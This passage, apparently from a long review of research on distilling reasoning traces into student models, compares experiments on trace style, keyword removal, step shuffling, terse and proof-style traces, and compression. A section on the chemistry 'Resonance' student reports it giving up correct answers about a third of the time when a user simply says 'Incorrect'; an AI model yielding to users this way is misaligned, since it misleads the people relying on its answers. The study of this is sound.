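Lippmann and Yang then built two training sets from the same pool of questions in mathematics, science, logic and programming. R1 wrote the traces for one set, and GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, wrote the traces for the other. GPT-4o's prompt described the four types of pivot and told it to backtrack as much as possible and be explicit about any confusion. Each model had up to five attempts at a question, and only correct responses went into the sets. Each set held 18,242 traces, with similar average lengths (2,521 tokens for R1 and 2,101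 for GPT-4o) and numbers of pivots (93.4 and 89.1).

They fine-tuned three students on each set. They also trained students on GPT-4o's traces with a wrong final answer substituted, and on R1's questions and answers without any traces. Each cell gives the scores on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond:

| Training set | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 / 6.7 / 26.3 | 52.8 / 10.0 / 28.8 | 76.8 / 16.7 / 49.0 |
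| R1's traces | 68.4 / 23.3 / 31.3 | 78.2 / 33.3 / 38.9 | 89.0 / 53.3 / 56.1 |
| GPT-4o's imitations | 64.2 / 16.7 / 29.3 | 77.0 / 33.3 / 34.8 | 83.4 / 46.7 / 53.0 |
| Imitations with wrong answers | 48.2 / 10.0 / 28.4 | 62.8 / 20.0 / 29.9 | 80.2 / 26.7 / 51.3 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 / 6.7 / 26.9 | 56.2 / 13.3 / 30.0 | 78.8 / 20.0 / 49.8 |

On average over the three tests, GPT-4o's imitations improved the students 73 to 91% as much as R1's own traces did. This range may slightly overstate how well the imitations work. To make the sets equal in size, Lippmann and Yang dropped about 7,500 of R1's traces on questions missing from GPT-4o's set, and many of those questions were probably among the harder ones.

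The 32B student also solved 14 of the 30 AIME problems, while its teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 5 even with the special prompt. The student is unlikely to have copied this ability from a weaker teacher, so the traces probably taught it to apply the mathematics it already knew in longer attempts with more checking. GPT-4o had also written its doubts because the prompt asked for them, so a student can apparently benefit from traces in which "wait" appears only because it was requested.

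However, Lippmann and Yang define style broadly, to include the length of a trace and how often it backtracks, and GPT-4o's imitations had all of these features. The experiment shows that much of the benefit remains when a weaker model writes in R1's style. It does not show that the wording alone would be enough, because no training set contained the pivots without the checks and changes of approach that they introduce.

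The students trained on wrong answers still beat their starting models on every test, but the traces behind those answers were mostly sound. GPT-4o-mini had only replaced the answer with a made-up one in the same format, and Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that the reasoning before it was still correct. This small change removed about 60% of the improvement from the imitations.

### Damaging the words or the order

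In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited traces from a single teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Alibaba reasoning model. They started with 4,618 correct mathematics traces and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student.

Some edits changed the content of the steps. Li and colleagues replaced digits with random ones, or removed twelve keywords and phrases such as "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "let me verify". In a separate condition, they used traces that had reached wrong answers. Other edits changed how the steps fitted together. A Llama model divided each trace into steps at each check, reflection or change of course. The researchers then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems, but left the written solution after the trace intact. In the invented trace about $2^{100}$, a shuffle might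 put "That contradicts the 4" before any 4 has appeared.

These are the main results. OlympiadBench is a larger set of competition problems, and the average also includes AMC23.

| Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 84.8 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Intact | 40.0 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | 30.0 | 88.6 | 56.1 | 63.1 |
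| 70% of digits random | 30.0 | 85.6 | 54.8 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All keywords removed | 33.3 | 86.6 | 54.4 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3 | 81.8 | 49.1 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 13.3 | 79.2 | 45.4 | 49.5 |
| All steps from other problems | 10.0 | 77.0 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but its four scores average 54.2. With 54.2 as the baseline, the student kept about 72% of its improvement when the keywords were missing and about 16% when the steps were out of order.

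The effect of removing the keywords is uncertain. Removing 20% of them gave an average score of 62.3, removing half gave 65.9, and removing all gave 63.0. Since the scores do not fall steadily, differences of three points between training runs may be due to chance. The true loss could be close to zero or more than a quarter of the improvement. Shuffling only a third of the steps also gave 62.3, so the evidence that order matters comes from heavier disruption of the steps.

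The two edits also differ greatly in size. Keywords make up perhaps one token in a hundred, while a full shuffle changes what comes before almost every step. Li and colleagues do not make clear whether they removed only the phrases or the whole sentences containing them. Either way, much of the first-person wording would have remained. For example, their sample trace begins "So I've got this problem here", which contains none of the twelve phrases.

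#### Why random digits did so little harm

The results for random digits seem to show that a student can learn from nonsense, but much of the correct information was still there. Suppose a share $c$ of the digits is replaced with random digits from 0 to 9. A replacement happens to match the original one time in ten, so the probabilities of the right digit and of any particular wrong one are

$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - 0.9c, \qquad P(\text{each wrong digit}) = 0.1c$$

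With $c = 0.7$, the right digit has a 37% chance of appearing and each other digit has a 7% chance. The right digit is still about five times as likely as any other, so a student that picks the most probable digit can still calculate correctly. With $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally likely, and the average score falls to 2.7%. The student can apparently tolerate random errors as long as it can still detect the correct pattern.

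#### Keywords without anything to reconsider

After training on shuffled traces, the student solved 7 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 12 after training on intact traces. Its responses were longer, averaging 18,054 tokens instead of 13,088, and contained more reconsideration keywords, averaging 210 instead of 143. (Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report 15,902 tokens and 261 keywords for what appears to be the same intact-trace student.)

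More than 92% of responses from the student trained on shuffled traces began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Imitation of the training data could produce this figure. The researchers had divided the traces at changes of course, so most steps after the first probably began with such a phrase. If a typical trace had 12 steps, shuffling would put one of these later steps first 11 times out of 12, or 92% of the time. The student's opening "Wait" reproduced a pattern in its training data and did not indicate that it had found an error.

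With all the steps deleted, the student trained only on the worked solutions. Its AIME responses shrank to about 620 tokens, and its average score fell below the untrained model's. Length could explain much of this drop. It is less likely to explain why the student trained on steps from other problems did even worse, since that student's responses still averaged around 5,300 tokens on each test. That student referred to earlier approaches it had not tried and announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

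Order matters partly because a model can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a shuffled trace states a result before the calculation behind it, the student learns to guess the result. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes using this limit to protect a company's traces from copying. GPT-4o rewrites each trace so that the conclusion of every passage comes before its reasoning. People can still follow the text, and may even find it easier to read, but a student has to predict each conclusion before working it out.

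### Where the two experiments agree

Listing the components of the voice separately resolves most of the apparent conflict between style and structure. The last column shows what share of the improvement from unedited R1 or QwQ traces the students kept. These shares are only roughly comparable because the students and tests differ.

| Training text | First person | Doubt words | Checks and backtracking | Order | Improvement kept |
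|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's imitations of R1 | present | present | present | intact | 73–91% |
| QwQ traces without keywords | mostly present | mostly absent | mostly present | intact | 72% |
| QwQ traces with all steps shuffled | present | present | present but misplaced | broken | 16% |

Both experiments are consistent with a student needing to see checks and changes of approach in a sensible order. Lippmann and Yang's "style" includes most of Li and colleagues' "structure". Doubt words seem much less important, at least when the checks that usually follow them remain.

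The two wrong-answer results also fit this view. Li and colleagues' student kept 73% of its improvement when it learned from traces with wrong answers, while Lippmann and Yang's students kept about 40%. Li and colleagues used real failed attempts, in which the wrong answer presumably followed from an earlier mistake. Lippmann and Yang attached an unrelated answer to sound reasoning, so the last step did not follow from the rest. This mismatch could explain why their students kept less of the improvement, although the experiments also differ in other ways.

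The keyword result need not conflict with the finding that distilled students lost accuracy when experimenters blocked "wait" during generation. A student trained on traces without the keywords could learn to begin a check in some other way, and would then depend less on those words.

Neither experiment changed grammatical person by itself, so whether "I" contributes anything remains open.

### Evidence from later experiments

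These students are all models from 2025 or earlier, and later work supports some of the findings better than others. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that training only on flawed traces, or on a restricted set of questions, works nearly as well as the usual training, which uses correct traces for many questions. Models also improved substantially when they trained only on problems they could already solve. This supports the idea that distillation mainly teaches habits of reasoning rather than facts. Li and colleagues had found related evidence, since their student learned about as well when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

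*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) provides evidence that coherence matters outside mathematics. The researchers trained a student model to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a teacher that reasoned before acting. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a standard test, when trained with the full reasoning and 33.6% when trained without any. Cutting each passage of reasoning off at 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0%, and cutting at 250 lowered it to 26.8%. If the student benefited just from having more reasoning text, the shortened passages should have been better than none. The researchers suggest that it learned to stop in the middle of a thought.

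Neither of these results is about removing doubt words from otherwise intact traces, so the main evidence for the keyword finding is still Li and colleagues' 2025 student model.

### Reflection that leads nowhere

If students can copy "wait" without learning when to use it, some should reflect without making progress. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from distilled models. One model, working on a probability problem about people in a circle, repeated "the positions are considered up to" without finishing the sentence or giving an answer. Another, asked to describe a computer science degree without using the words "computer" or "science", repeatedly wrote "alternatively" and never replied.

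Yin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Sky-T1, a set of QwQ traces from the same project as Li and colleagues' work. None of the four improved on any test. On the MATH test, the 1B Llama model fell from 33.0% to 19.0%, while the 7B Qwen model barely changed. The losses were much larger outside mathematics. On an English instruction-following test, the 7B model fell from 72.8% to 24.5%.

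Small models do not always fail this way. Lippmann and Yang's 3B Llama student improved greatly after training on R1's traces, and so did DeepSeek's own 1.5B student. Yin and colleagues also got better results from the same four models with different traces, in which ordinary chat models wrote the steps and a program checked each answer. When an answer was wrong, the program could start a new step with "Wait! something is wrong, let's think again." After training on these traces, the 1B model rose to 38.6% on MATH and the 7B model to 73.4% on the English instructions.

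In these traces, "wait" could follow an error the program had detected, rather than a suspicion that might be unfounded. This may have helped the students learn when a correction was needed. The new traces also had different authors and probably different lengths, so the placement of "wait" is only one possible reason for the improvement.

It is also unclear how often unfinished reflection caused the losses. Yin and colleagues do not give the share of missing answers for the students trained on QwQ's traces. The worst rates they report came after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. An 8B student trained on the team's own traces gave no answer to 1.8% of planning problems after fine-tuning but to 93.6% after preference training, so plain imitation was not the main cause in that case.

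#### Effort compared with people's

In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether R1's students write more on problems that people find harder. They used arithmetic, logic and everyday reasoning tasks for which earlier researchers had recorded people's response times. The average correlation between the length of a model's reasoning and those times was 0.64 for R1, 0.34 for its six students and 0.53 for six ordinary assistants from the students' model families. The students were still more accurate than those assistants, averaging 90.0% against 85.7%.

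Hu, Peng and colleagues conclude that distillation copies the length of R1's reasoning but not its sense of when to think longer. They also report that the students needed about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the assistants, and interpret this as a fixed multiplier that applies whatever the difficulty. That cannot be the whole explanation. They correlate the logarithm of the length $C$ with the logarithm of people's response time $R$, and multiplying every length by the same number leaves this correlation unchanged:

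$$\text{corr}(\log 2.44\,C,\ \log R) = \text{corr}(\log C + \log 2.44,\ \log R) = \text{corr}(\log C,\ \log R)$$

A drop from 0.53 to 0.34 means that the students must also have spread their effort differently across problems. The multiplier describes averages only.

The comparison does not show that distillation caused the drop either, because five of the six assistants are not the models DeepSeek fine-tuned to make its students.

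The students did not follow R1's pattern closely, which is the more interesting result for the question of a self-model. After adjusting for differences between tasks, their lengths correlated with R1's at only 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the assistants. A student that copied R1's effort problem by problem should have shown a stronger correlation. The students may have written more on problems they found hard themselves, or their lengths may have varied for no useful reason. Comparing each student's lengths with its own error rates would help separate these possibilities, but Hu, Peng and colleagues used people as the standard.

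### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the original student

A student's reflective sentences might come from the teacher, or the student's starting model might already have been able to write them. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, compared three models' probabilities for each sentence that a distilled student wrote. The three were the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they used the geometric mean:

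$$p = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\Big)$$

A sentence counts as "shared" if its probabilities under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student are all within 0.1 of each other. Otherwise, it is assigned to the teacher or the original student if that model's probability exceeds the other's by a minimum margin, set between 0.1 and 0.2. The remaining sentences are "boosted". For example, a sentence with probabilities of 0.60 under the teacher, 0.30 under the original student and 0.70 under the distilled student counts as a teacher sentence. With 0.45, 0.40 and 0.70, it counts as boosted, because distillation made it more likely and the teacher's and original student's probabilities differ by only 0.05.

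Liu and colleagues tested R1's 7B Qwen student, an 8B student of a later R1 version, and a 32B model trained on LIMO-v2. Teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. The original students' typical sentences already included some checking and changes of direction, and the boosted sentences included more. Distillation therefore seems to strengthen the student's existing reflective habits as well as add new ones.

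Correct responses contained more teacher sentences than wrong ones. In the two smaller students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong responses, so strengthening an existing habit did not always help. However, the link between teacher sentences and correct responses may partly result from the method. R1 is better at math and tends to give correct steps a higher probability than the original student does, so a correct step could count as a teacher sentence even if the student would have produced it anyway. Context length creates a similar problem for the 7B student. Its starting model could handle only about 4,000 tokens, and soon after that point most sentences counted as teacher sentences, perhaps because the starting model could no longer predict the text well.

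The researchers then used the method to choose training data. For each question, they picked the R1 response with the most teacher sentences, which raised a 4B student's average score from 56.2 with random choice to 58.7. Picking the longest response raised it to 57.9. A longer response is likely to contain both more checks and more phrases typical of R1, so most of the improvement cannot be attributed to either one.

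## Proof-style and other impersonal traces as replacements

A student model trained on QwQ's traces without "wait" and "hmm" kept most of its improvement, but its training text still contained most of the first-person wording. A developer who wants traces with no speaker could rewrite each one as a log of the work, mistakes included, or reduce it to a proof, and a student would learn different things from each format.

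### One trace rewritten twice

As an impersonal log, the invented trace about $2^{100}$ might read:

1. Target: the remainder of $2^{100}$ on division by 7.
2. $2^6 = 64 = 9\cdot 7 + 1$, so $2^6$ leaves 1.
3. $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 2$, so $2^{100}$ leaves $2^2 = 4$.
4. Check with the cycle of 3: $2^3 = 8$ leaves 1, and $100 = 3\cdot 33 + 1$, so $2^{100}$ leaves 2.
5. Conflict between 4 and 2. Return to line 3.
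6. $6\cdot 16 = 96$, so $100 = 6\cdot 16 + 4$, and $2^4 = 16$ leaves 2.
7. Both routes give 2.

This version removes "I", "okay" and the claim to be rusty. It keeps the slip, the check, the conflict and the repair, so a student could still learn derivation tracking from it. But it also removes the stated doubt, so line 4 starts a check for no visible reason. An editor could restore the doubt without the first person by adding "Line 3 unverified" or "chance of error in line 3: 0.3".

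The proof needs only two lines:

1. $2^3 = 8$ leaves 1 on division by 7, and $100 = 3\cdot 33 + 1$.
2. So $2^{100} = (2^3)^{33}\cdot 2$ leaves $1\cdot 2 = 2$.

A proof records only the result of a search. It leaves out the slip, its repair, and the fact that the solver began with sixes. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants the answer, but a student trained on the proof learns to start with $2^3$ from the question alone. That is easy to guess here, but on an olympiad problem a solver may try four substitutions before the fifth one works, and a student trained on the proof has to predict the fifth immediately.

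A simple model shows when this matters. Let $q$ be the chance that a student's chosen method works, and $d$ the chance that it notices when a method has failed. If it can try up to $K$ methods, each with the same chance of working, its accuracy is

$$A = q\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[(1-q)\,d\big]^k$$

With $q = 0.4$, a student that always commits to its first method is right 40% of the time. If it notices 80% of its failures and can try up to three methods, it is right 68% of the time. On familiar problems with $q = 0.95$, noticing failures and trying again at the same rates raises accuracy only from 95% to 99%. Proofs should therefore work best as training text for narrow tasks. This fits the earlier finding that short, confident answers did well on six types of chemistry question and badly on unfamiliar mathematics.

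### Terse traces from gpt-oss

The largest relevant experiments compare R1 with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes much shorter traces. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, collected a trace from each model for 242,000 mathematics problems that both had solved. R1's responses averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss's about 3,500. They fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter students on each set. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, did the same with about 500,000 problems and four students. Yang and colleagues compared eleven teachers, including these two, using 5,000 problems.

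A short trace can still use "I" or "we" in every line, and neither of the two larger studies counts pronouns. The gpt-oss traces also state some doubt, since Li, Xi and colleagues list "wait", "actually" and "might" among the words in them that are hard for a student to predict. The comparison therefore tests a more direct style of reasoning without controlling for grammatical person.

These are results for six of the students. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tests differ.

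| Study | Problems | Student | R1's traces | gpt-oss's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3 | 40.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 5,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | Mistral-Nemo, 12B | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 | Nemotron-Nano, 12B | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Li, Xi and colleagues | 500,000 | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
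| Li, Xi and colleagues | 500,000 | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |

The two middle rows give AIME 2025 scores, and the others give averages over four or five tests. The Nemotron student solved 25 of the 30 AIME problems whether it was trained on gpt-oss's traces or R1's, but it wrote 7,980 tokens per response after training on gpt-oss's and 20,179 after training on R1's. That is a large saving in tokens, but the equal scores are less impressive than they look.

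Shmidman and colleagues scored the students by pass@8, which hides differences in reliability. Nvidia had also included R1's traces in Nemotron's earlier training, and the loss on them was low from the start of fine-tuning and barely moved. Nemotron may have learned from R1 how to search and then learned from gpt-oss to write less.

Mistral-Nemo is a cleaner case, because its developers released it before reasoning models existed. It solved nine AIME problems after training on gpt-oss's traces and seven after training on R1's. But the R1-trained version averaged 29,328 tokens per response, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of its attempts probably ended before reaching an answer. The runs also differed in how many times they repeated their training data. Each processed about 11.5 billion tokens, which is roughly three passes through R1's traces and 14 through gpt-oss's.

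#### Why the ranking reverses

R1 was the better teacher for all five of Yang and colleagues' students, but gpt-oss was better for all four of Li, Xi and colleagues'. The amount of data may explain this difference. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B had a surprisal of 1.36 per token on text from gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, against 0.83 on R1's. Five thousand examples may be too few to learn an unfamiliar style, while half a million are enough. The loss curves fit this account. In Li, Xi and colleagues' runs, the loss levelled off at 0.2 to 0.3 on R1's traces and at about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, so gpt-oss's traces produced better students even though they were harder to predict.

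The token limit explains part of the gap in the larger study. When Li, Xi and colleagues raised it from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens, the R1-trained Qwen2.5-7B improved from 49.5 to 54.9, about what the gpt-oss-trained version had scored under the lower limit. The gpt-oss-trained students were still ahead under the higher limit, and longer training didn't close the gap either.

Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the rest to how the two teachers search. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 label each sentence in 100 traces per teacher by what it did. Multiplying the shares by the number of sentences gives these approximate counts per trace:

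| Type of sentence | R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new idea or path | 87 (33.3%) | 25 (22.5%) |
| Deduces from what came before | 161 (62.0%) | 84 (74.6%) |
| Verifies or backtracks | 12 (4.7%) | 3 (2.9%) |

After proposing one idea, R1 proposed another in the next sentence 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Models distilled from R1 learned to do the same. When asked where a parabola meets a rotated copy of itself, one of them wrote a string of sentences beginning "Perhaps" and tried to infer the answer from the requested format. The deliberation was aimless even though the prose was nearly impersonal, with "I" in almost none of those sentences.

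Deleting a random 10% of the sentences hurt gpt-oss's traces more than R1's, as one would expect if more of R1's sentences didn't contribute to the answer. Li, Xi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a filtering experiment, in which they ranked R1's traces by the share of sentences containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 when trained on the full set, 59.6 on the half with the fewest such sentences, and 56.2 on the half with the most.

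"Perhaps" and "alternatively" are both on Kim and colleagues' list of doubt markers, so a training set with fewer doubt markers produced a better student. This may not contradict the losses that followed when researchers suppressed doubt, because the filter chose among whole traces that R1 had written without seeing a solution, and the chosen traces still contained R1's checks and changes of method. Removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5, so length mattered too. Students seem to benefit from long work with fewer abandoned ideas. The filter also changed which problems were in the set, so the words themselves may have contributed little to the improvement.

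### Fixed-format traces in chemistry

The closest published example of proof-style training text comes from chemistry. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models called Resonance to predict a reaction's main product from its ingredients. The teacher was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers gave it the ingredients and product of 40,000 reactions from US patents and asked it to explain each reaction in 150 to 300 words under five headings, including reaction type, mechanism and the role of each reagent.

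The sample trace that Aneesh and colleagues print names the reaction, lists the bonds that break and form, and goes through the mechanism in numbered steps. It doesn't mention a reasoner, express doubt or include a failed attempt. One line has the wrong nitrogen atom attacking, and nothing in the format prompts a check that would catch this mistake. Kimi K3 did some hidden reasoning before it wrote each explanation, but Aneesh and colleagues trained the students only on the finished text.

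The main student, Qwen3-8B, changed its manner completely:

| | Before training | After training on Kimi K3's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 3,934 | 488 |
| Traces with a backtracking phrase | 100% | 12.6% |
| Backtracking phrases per 1,000 tokens | 11.9 | 0.27 |
| Correct products | 1.2% | 31.0% |

A backtracking phrase appeared in 10.6% of the teacher's traces, so the student matched its training text closely. Even these low figures may be too high, because the list of phrases includes "instead" and "rather than".

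Accuracy rose and deliberation almost vanished, but the two changes may be unrelated. Before training, the student had too little knowledge of chemistry for reconsidering to help, and its valid answers were often copies of one of the ingredients. It was then trained on 40,000 reactions with their products. Aneesh and colleagues did not train a student on the products alone, or on deliberative traces for the same reactions, so the format's contribution is unknown.

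Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger student, gained far more from the same text. It rose from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above the 57.4% that its teacher, Kimi K3, scored without seeing the product. Part of this gain came from completing its reasoning more often. Before training, it finished within 16,384 tokens in only 40.8% of cases, and it was right in 54.2% of those. The comparison with Kimi K3 also favors the student, because the patent data often omits the reagent that drives a reaction. Kimi K3 then tended to answer that nothing happens, while the students had learned what the data leaves out. Even so, a capable model can evidently do very well on a narrow task after learning from impersonal, single-pass explanations.

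#### Giving up correct answers

Aneesh and colleagues also tested what the 8B student did when a user challenged its answer. They sent the same challenge whether the answer was right or wrong, and compared its effect with that of a neutral request to review the answer. The table shows the student after training on the teacher's traces and after two further rounds of training on its own outputs, which raised its accuracy to 42.8%.

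| Message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral review, first stage | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| "Incorrect", first stage | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Neutral review, last stage | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| "Incorrect", last stage | 32.3% | 6.4% |

When the researchers asked the student to consider alternatives, backtracking phrases became 2.4 times as common, but accuracy did not improve. They interpret this as obedience to the user, and suspect that the student never learned when and how to revise because its training text rarely included revisions.

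The experiment can't confirm this suspicion, though it is reasonable. Aneesh and colleagues did not challenge Qwen3-8B before training, or a student trained on deliberative traces. Models that constantly write "wait" also give in to users. The student had no derivation to re-examine because the chat format deleted its earlier trace. Its answers were also unstable without a challenge. Asking the first-stage student again from scratch turned 41.8% of its right answers into wrong ones.

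The figures also don't show whether the student can detect its own errors. If it can, it should abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, but the table counts only the wrong answers that became right, not those it replaced with a different wrong product.

Aneesh and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be short and lack backtracking because they asked for a concise fixed format or because they showed the teacher the product. Making the teacher predict the product before filling in the five headings would separate these causes, because its text would then contain no more knowledge than a student could have.

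### Shortening traces before training

Rewriting an existing trace avoids asking the teacher for a new style. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and a similar number from gpt-oss-120b. Two other models then rewrote each trace, with instructions to keep the essential logical steps, the key insights and the answer. The rewritten traces were between 8.6% and 21.0% of the original length.

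This is how four students scored after full fine-tuning on the Qwen traces, as a percentage of all test questions:

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten by Llama-3.3-70B | Rewritten by Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 66.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6 | 83.4 | 81.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 81.5 | 76.9 | 75.4 |

The original traces produced higher accuracy than the rewrites in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. Griot and colleagues emphasise that students trained on the rewrites kept up to 96% of the accuracy they reached with the originals, but students can reach part of that accuracy without any traces. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the 9B student scored 78.1% after training on answers alone, 83.0% after training on the Llama rewrites and 86.2% after training on the originals. The rewrites therefore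 provided about 60% of the improvement that the original traces gave over answers alone.

To test whether the rewriting preserved anything useful, Griot and colleagues also cut the original traces to the length of the Ministral versions. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the cut traces than with the rewritten ones, as did the smallest student with LoRA. For the two stronger students, the cut traces were competitive with the Ministral rewrites. Testing limited all these students to 8,192 output tokens, which penalised those trained on long traces. In mathematics, the Llama student did better with rewritten traces (70.2% and 68.1%, against 67.1%), probably because it reached the limit less often.

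These numbers are difficult to apply to the first-person voice. An instruction to keep only the essential steps probably removes failed attempts, doubts and self-addressed remarks together, and Griot and colleagues do not report whether any "I" remains. The rewriting models also saw the answer, so they could tell which attempts to drop. Nearly three fifths of the Qwen traces are for questions from a single medical multiple-choice set, where recalling facts matters more than search. The larger students' losses were also greatest in medicine.

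*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) suggests that moderate shortening is much safer. Students stayed within 90% of their original accuracy over a wide range of shortening, then deteriorated quickly past a threshold. Performance was more fragile in mathematics than in general subjects, and traces from teachers that reason at length could be shortened more before accuracy dropped sharply. This is consistent with the first cuts mostly removing repetition and later ones removing steps the answer depends on.

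The most relevant target for a proof-style replacement is the plain solution that a model such as R1 writes after its trace. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on several shortened targets made from R1's and QwQ-32B's responses to competition problems. Training on the final solutions gave the best balance of accuracy and length, and beat training on generic summaries of the trace at the same number of tokens. Unlike a summary, which may mention a result without the step that produced it, a written solution is at least complete and in order.

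A short target can have the best balance among short targets without matching the full trace. Li, Cao and colleagues trained a student only on the solutions, and it performed worse than before training. Heddaya and colleagues also found that cutting the reasoning short at test time made students write longer text after it. If a developer cleans up the trace but leaves the rest of the response unrestricted, some of the reasoning may move there.

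### Search logs and formal provers

A search algorithm's log records the search without a speaker, but the maze experiments showed that a student's copy of such a log may not record a real search. Outside mazes, there can also be too many paths to log. Ten options at each of six steps give a million complete paths, more than any trace can list. A long mathematical trace by R1 covers only a few of the possible paths, because R1 can partly predict which ideas are worth trying. A simple program's log would teach the student to work through options systematically, but not which ones to skip. Converting R1's traces into logs, as in the first rewrite of the $2^{100}$ trace, would keep R1's selection of ideas.

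In formal proving, the search can take place outside the model's text. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A language model can suggest the next step while another program keeps a tree of attempts, tests each suggestion and returns to an earlier point when a branch fails. Because that program does the backtracking, the model could learn mainly from finished proofs. The checker also catches every invalid step, so the model does not have to. It does not flag valid steps that fail to advance the proof, so the system still needs a way to select promising branches.

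Replacing first-person traces with formal proofs is probably the most natural way to build a capable mathematical system from impersonal data, but it works only where a program can check the steps. In much of engineering, simulations and unit tests can check parts of the reasoning, but no program checks all of it. Formal output also does not guarantee that the training data is impersonal. A prover that plans in ordinary language before writing formal steps could learn the first-person voice from its plans, so a designer would have to inspect those as well.

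### An experiment that would separate the parts

None of these comparisons changes grammatical person while leaving the rest of the trace alone. An experiment could do so by starting with one set of correct traces and keeping or removing three things: person, stated doubt and backtracking. That makes eight training sets. In the $2^{100}$ trace, one passage might take these forms:

| Kept | With "I" | Without a reasoner |
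|---|---|---|
| Doubt and backtracking | I'm not sure about the 4. I check with the cycle of 3, get 2, and go back to the division. | The 4 may be wrong. Check with the cycle of 3: 2. Return to the division. |
| Backtracking only | I check the 4 with the cycle of 3, get 2, and go back to the division. | Check the 4 with the cycle of 3: 2. Return to the division. |
| Doubt only | I'm not sure that 100 leaves 4 on division by 6, but I continue and get 2. | 100 may not leave 4 on division by 6. Continuing gives 2. |
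| Neither | I divide 100 by 6, which leaves 4, and get 2. | 100 leaves 4 on division by 6. This gives 2. |

The slip has to go along with the backtracking, because an unrepaired slip would leave a wrong answer.

The same model should rewrite all eight sets, including the one that keeps everything, because rewriting alone can make a text easier or harder to learn. When the model edits grammatical person or expressions of doubt, it should see only the passage and the text before it, since with later text it might reveal that a doubt turned out to be justified. To remove backtracking, however, the model has to know which attempts failed. Any drop in performance with the four sets that lack backtracking could therefore come from the influence of that knowledge on the edited text, as well as from the missing examples of recovery.

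Traces without backtracking are also shorter. The editor could lengthen them by writing out the algebra more fully, but not by adding checks, because checks are themselves control moves. At test time, the students should have a token limit far above what their traces need. They should also start from a base model that has seen few reasoning traces, such as Mistral-Nemo, which Shmidman and colleagues chose for this reason. The training data should contain no samples about the assistant's identity.

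#### How many problems and students it needs

Two students with similar scores often succeed on different problems. Between the first two stages of the 8B Resonance model, 25% of the 5,000 test reactions changed from right to wrong or the reverse, although accuracy rose by only 7.9 points. Let $\psi$ be the share of problems that exactly one of two students solves, and $\delta$ the difference in accuracy that the experiment should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of problems is about

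$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\psi}{\delta^2}$$

With $\psi = 0.25$ and a difference of three percentage points, $n$ is about 2,200. A single AIME has 30 problems, so with one attempt per problem it could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

Testing more problems doesn't help with another source of error, which is that training the same student twice gives different results. Aneesh and colleagues trained each version once and point out that their significance tests ignore this. If $s$ is the standard deviation between training runs, $r$ the number of students on each side of a comparison, and $\sigma$ the spread across problems of the difference between the two sides' success rates, then the standard error satisfies

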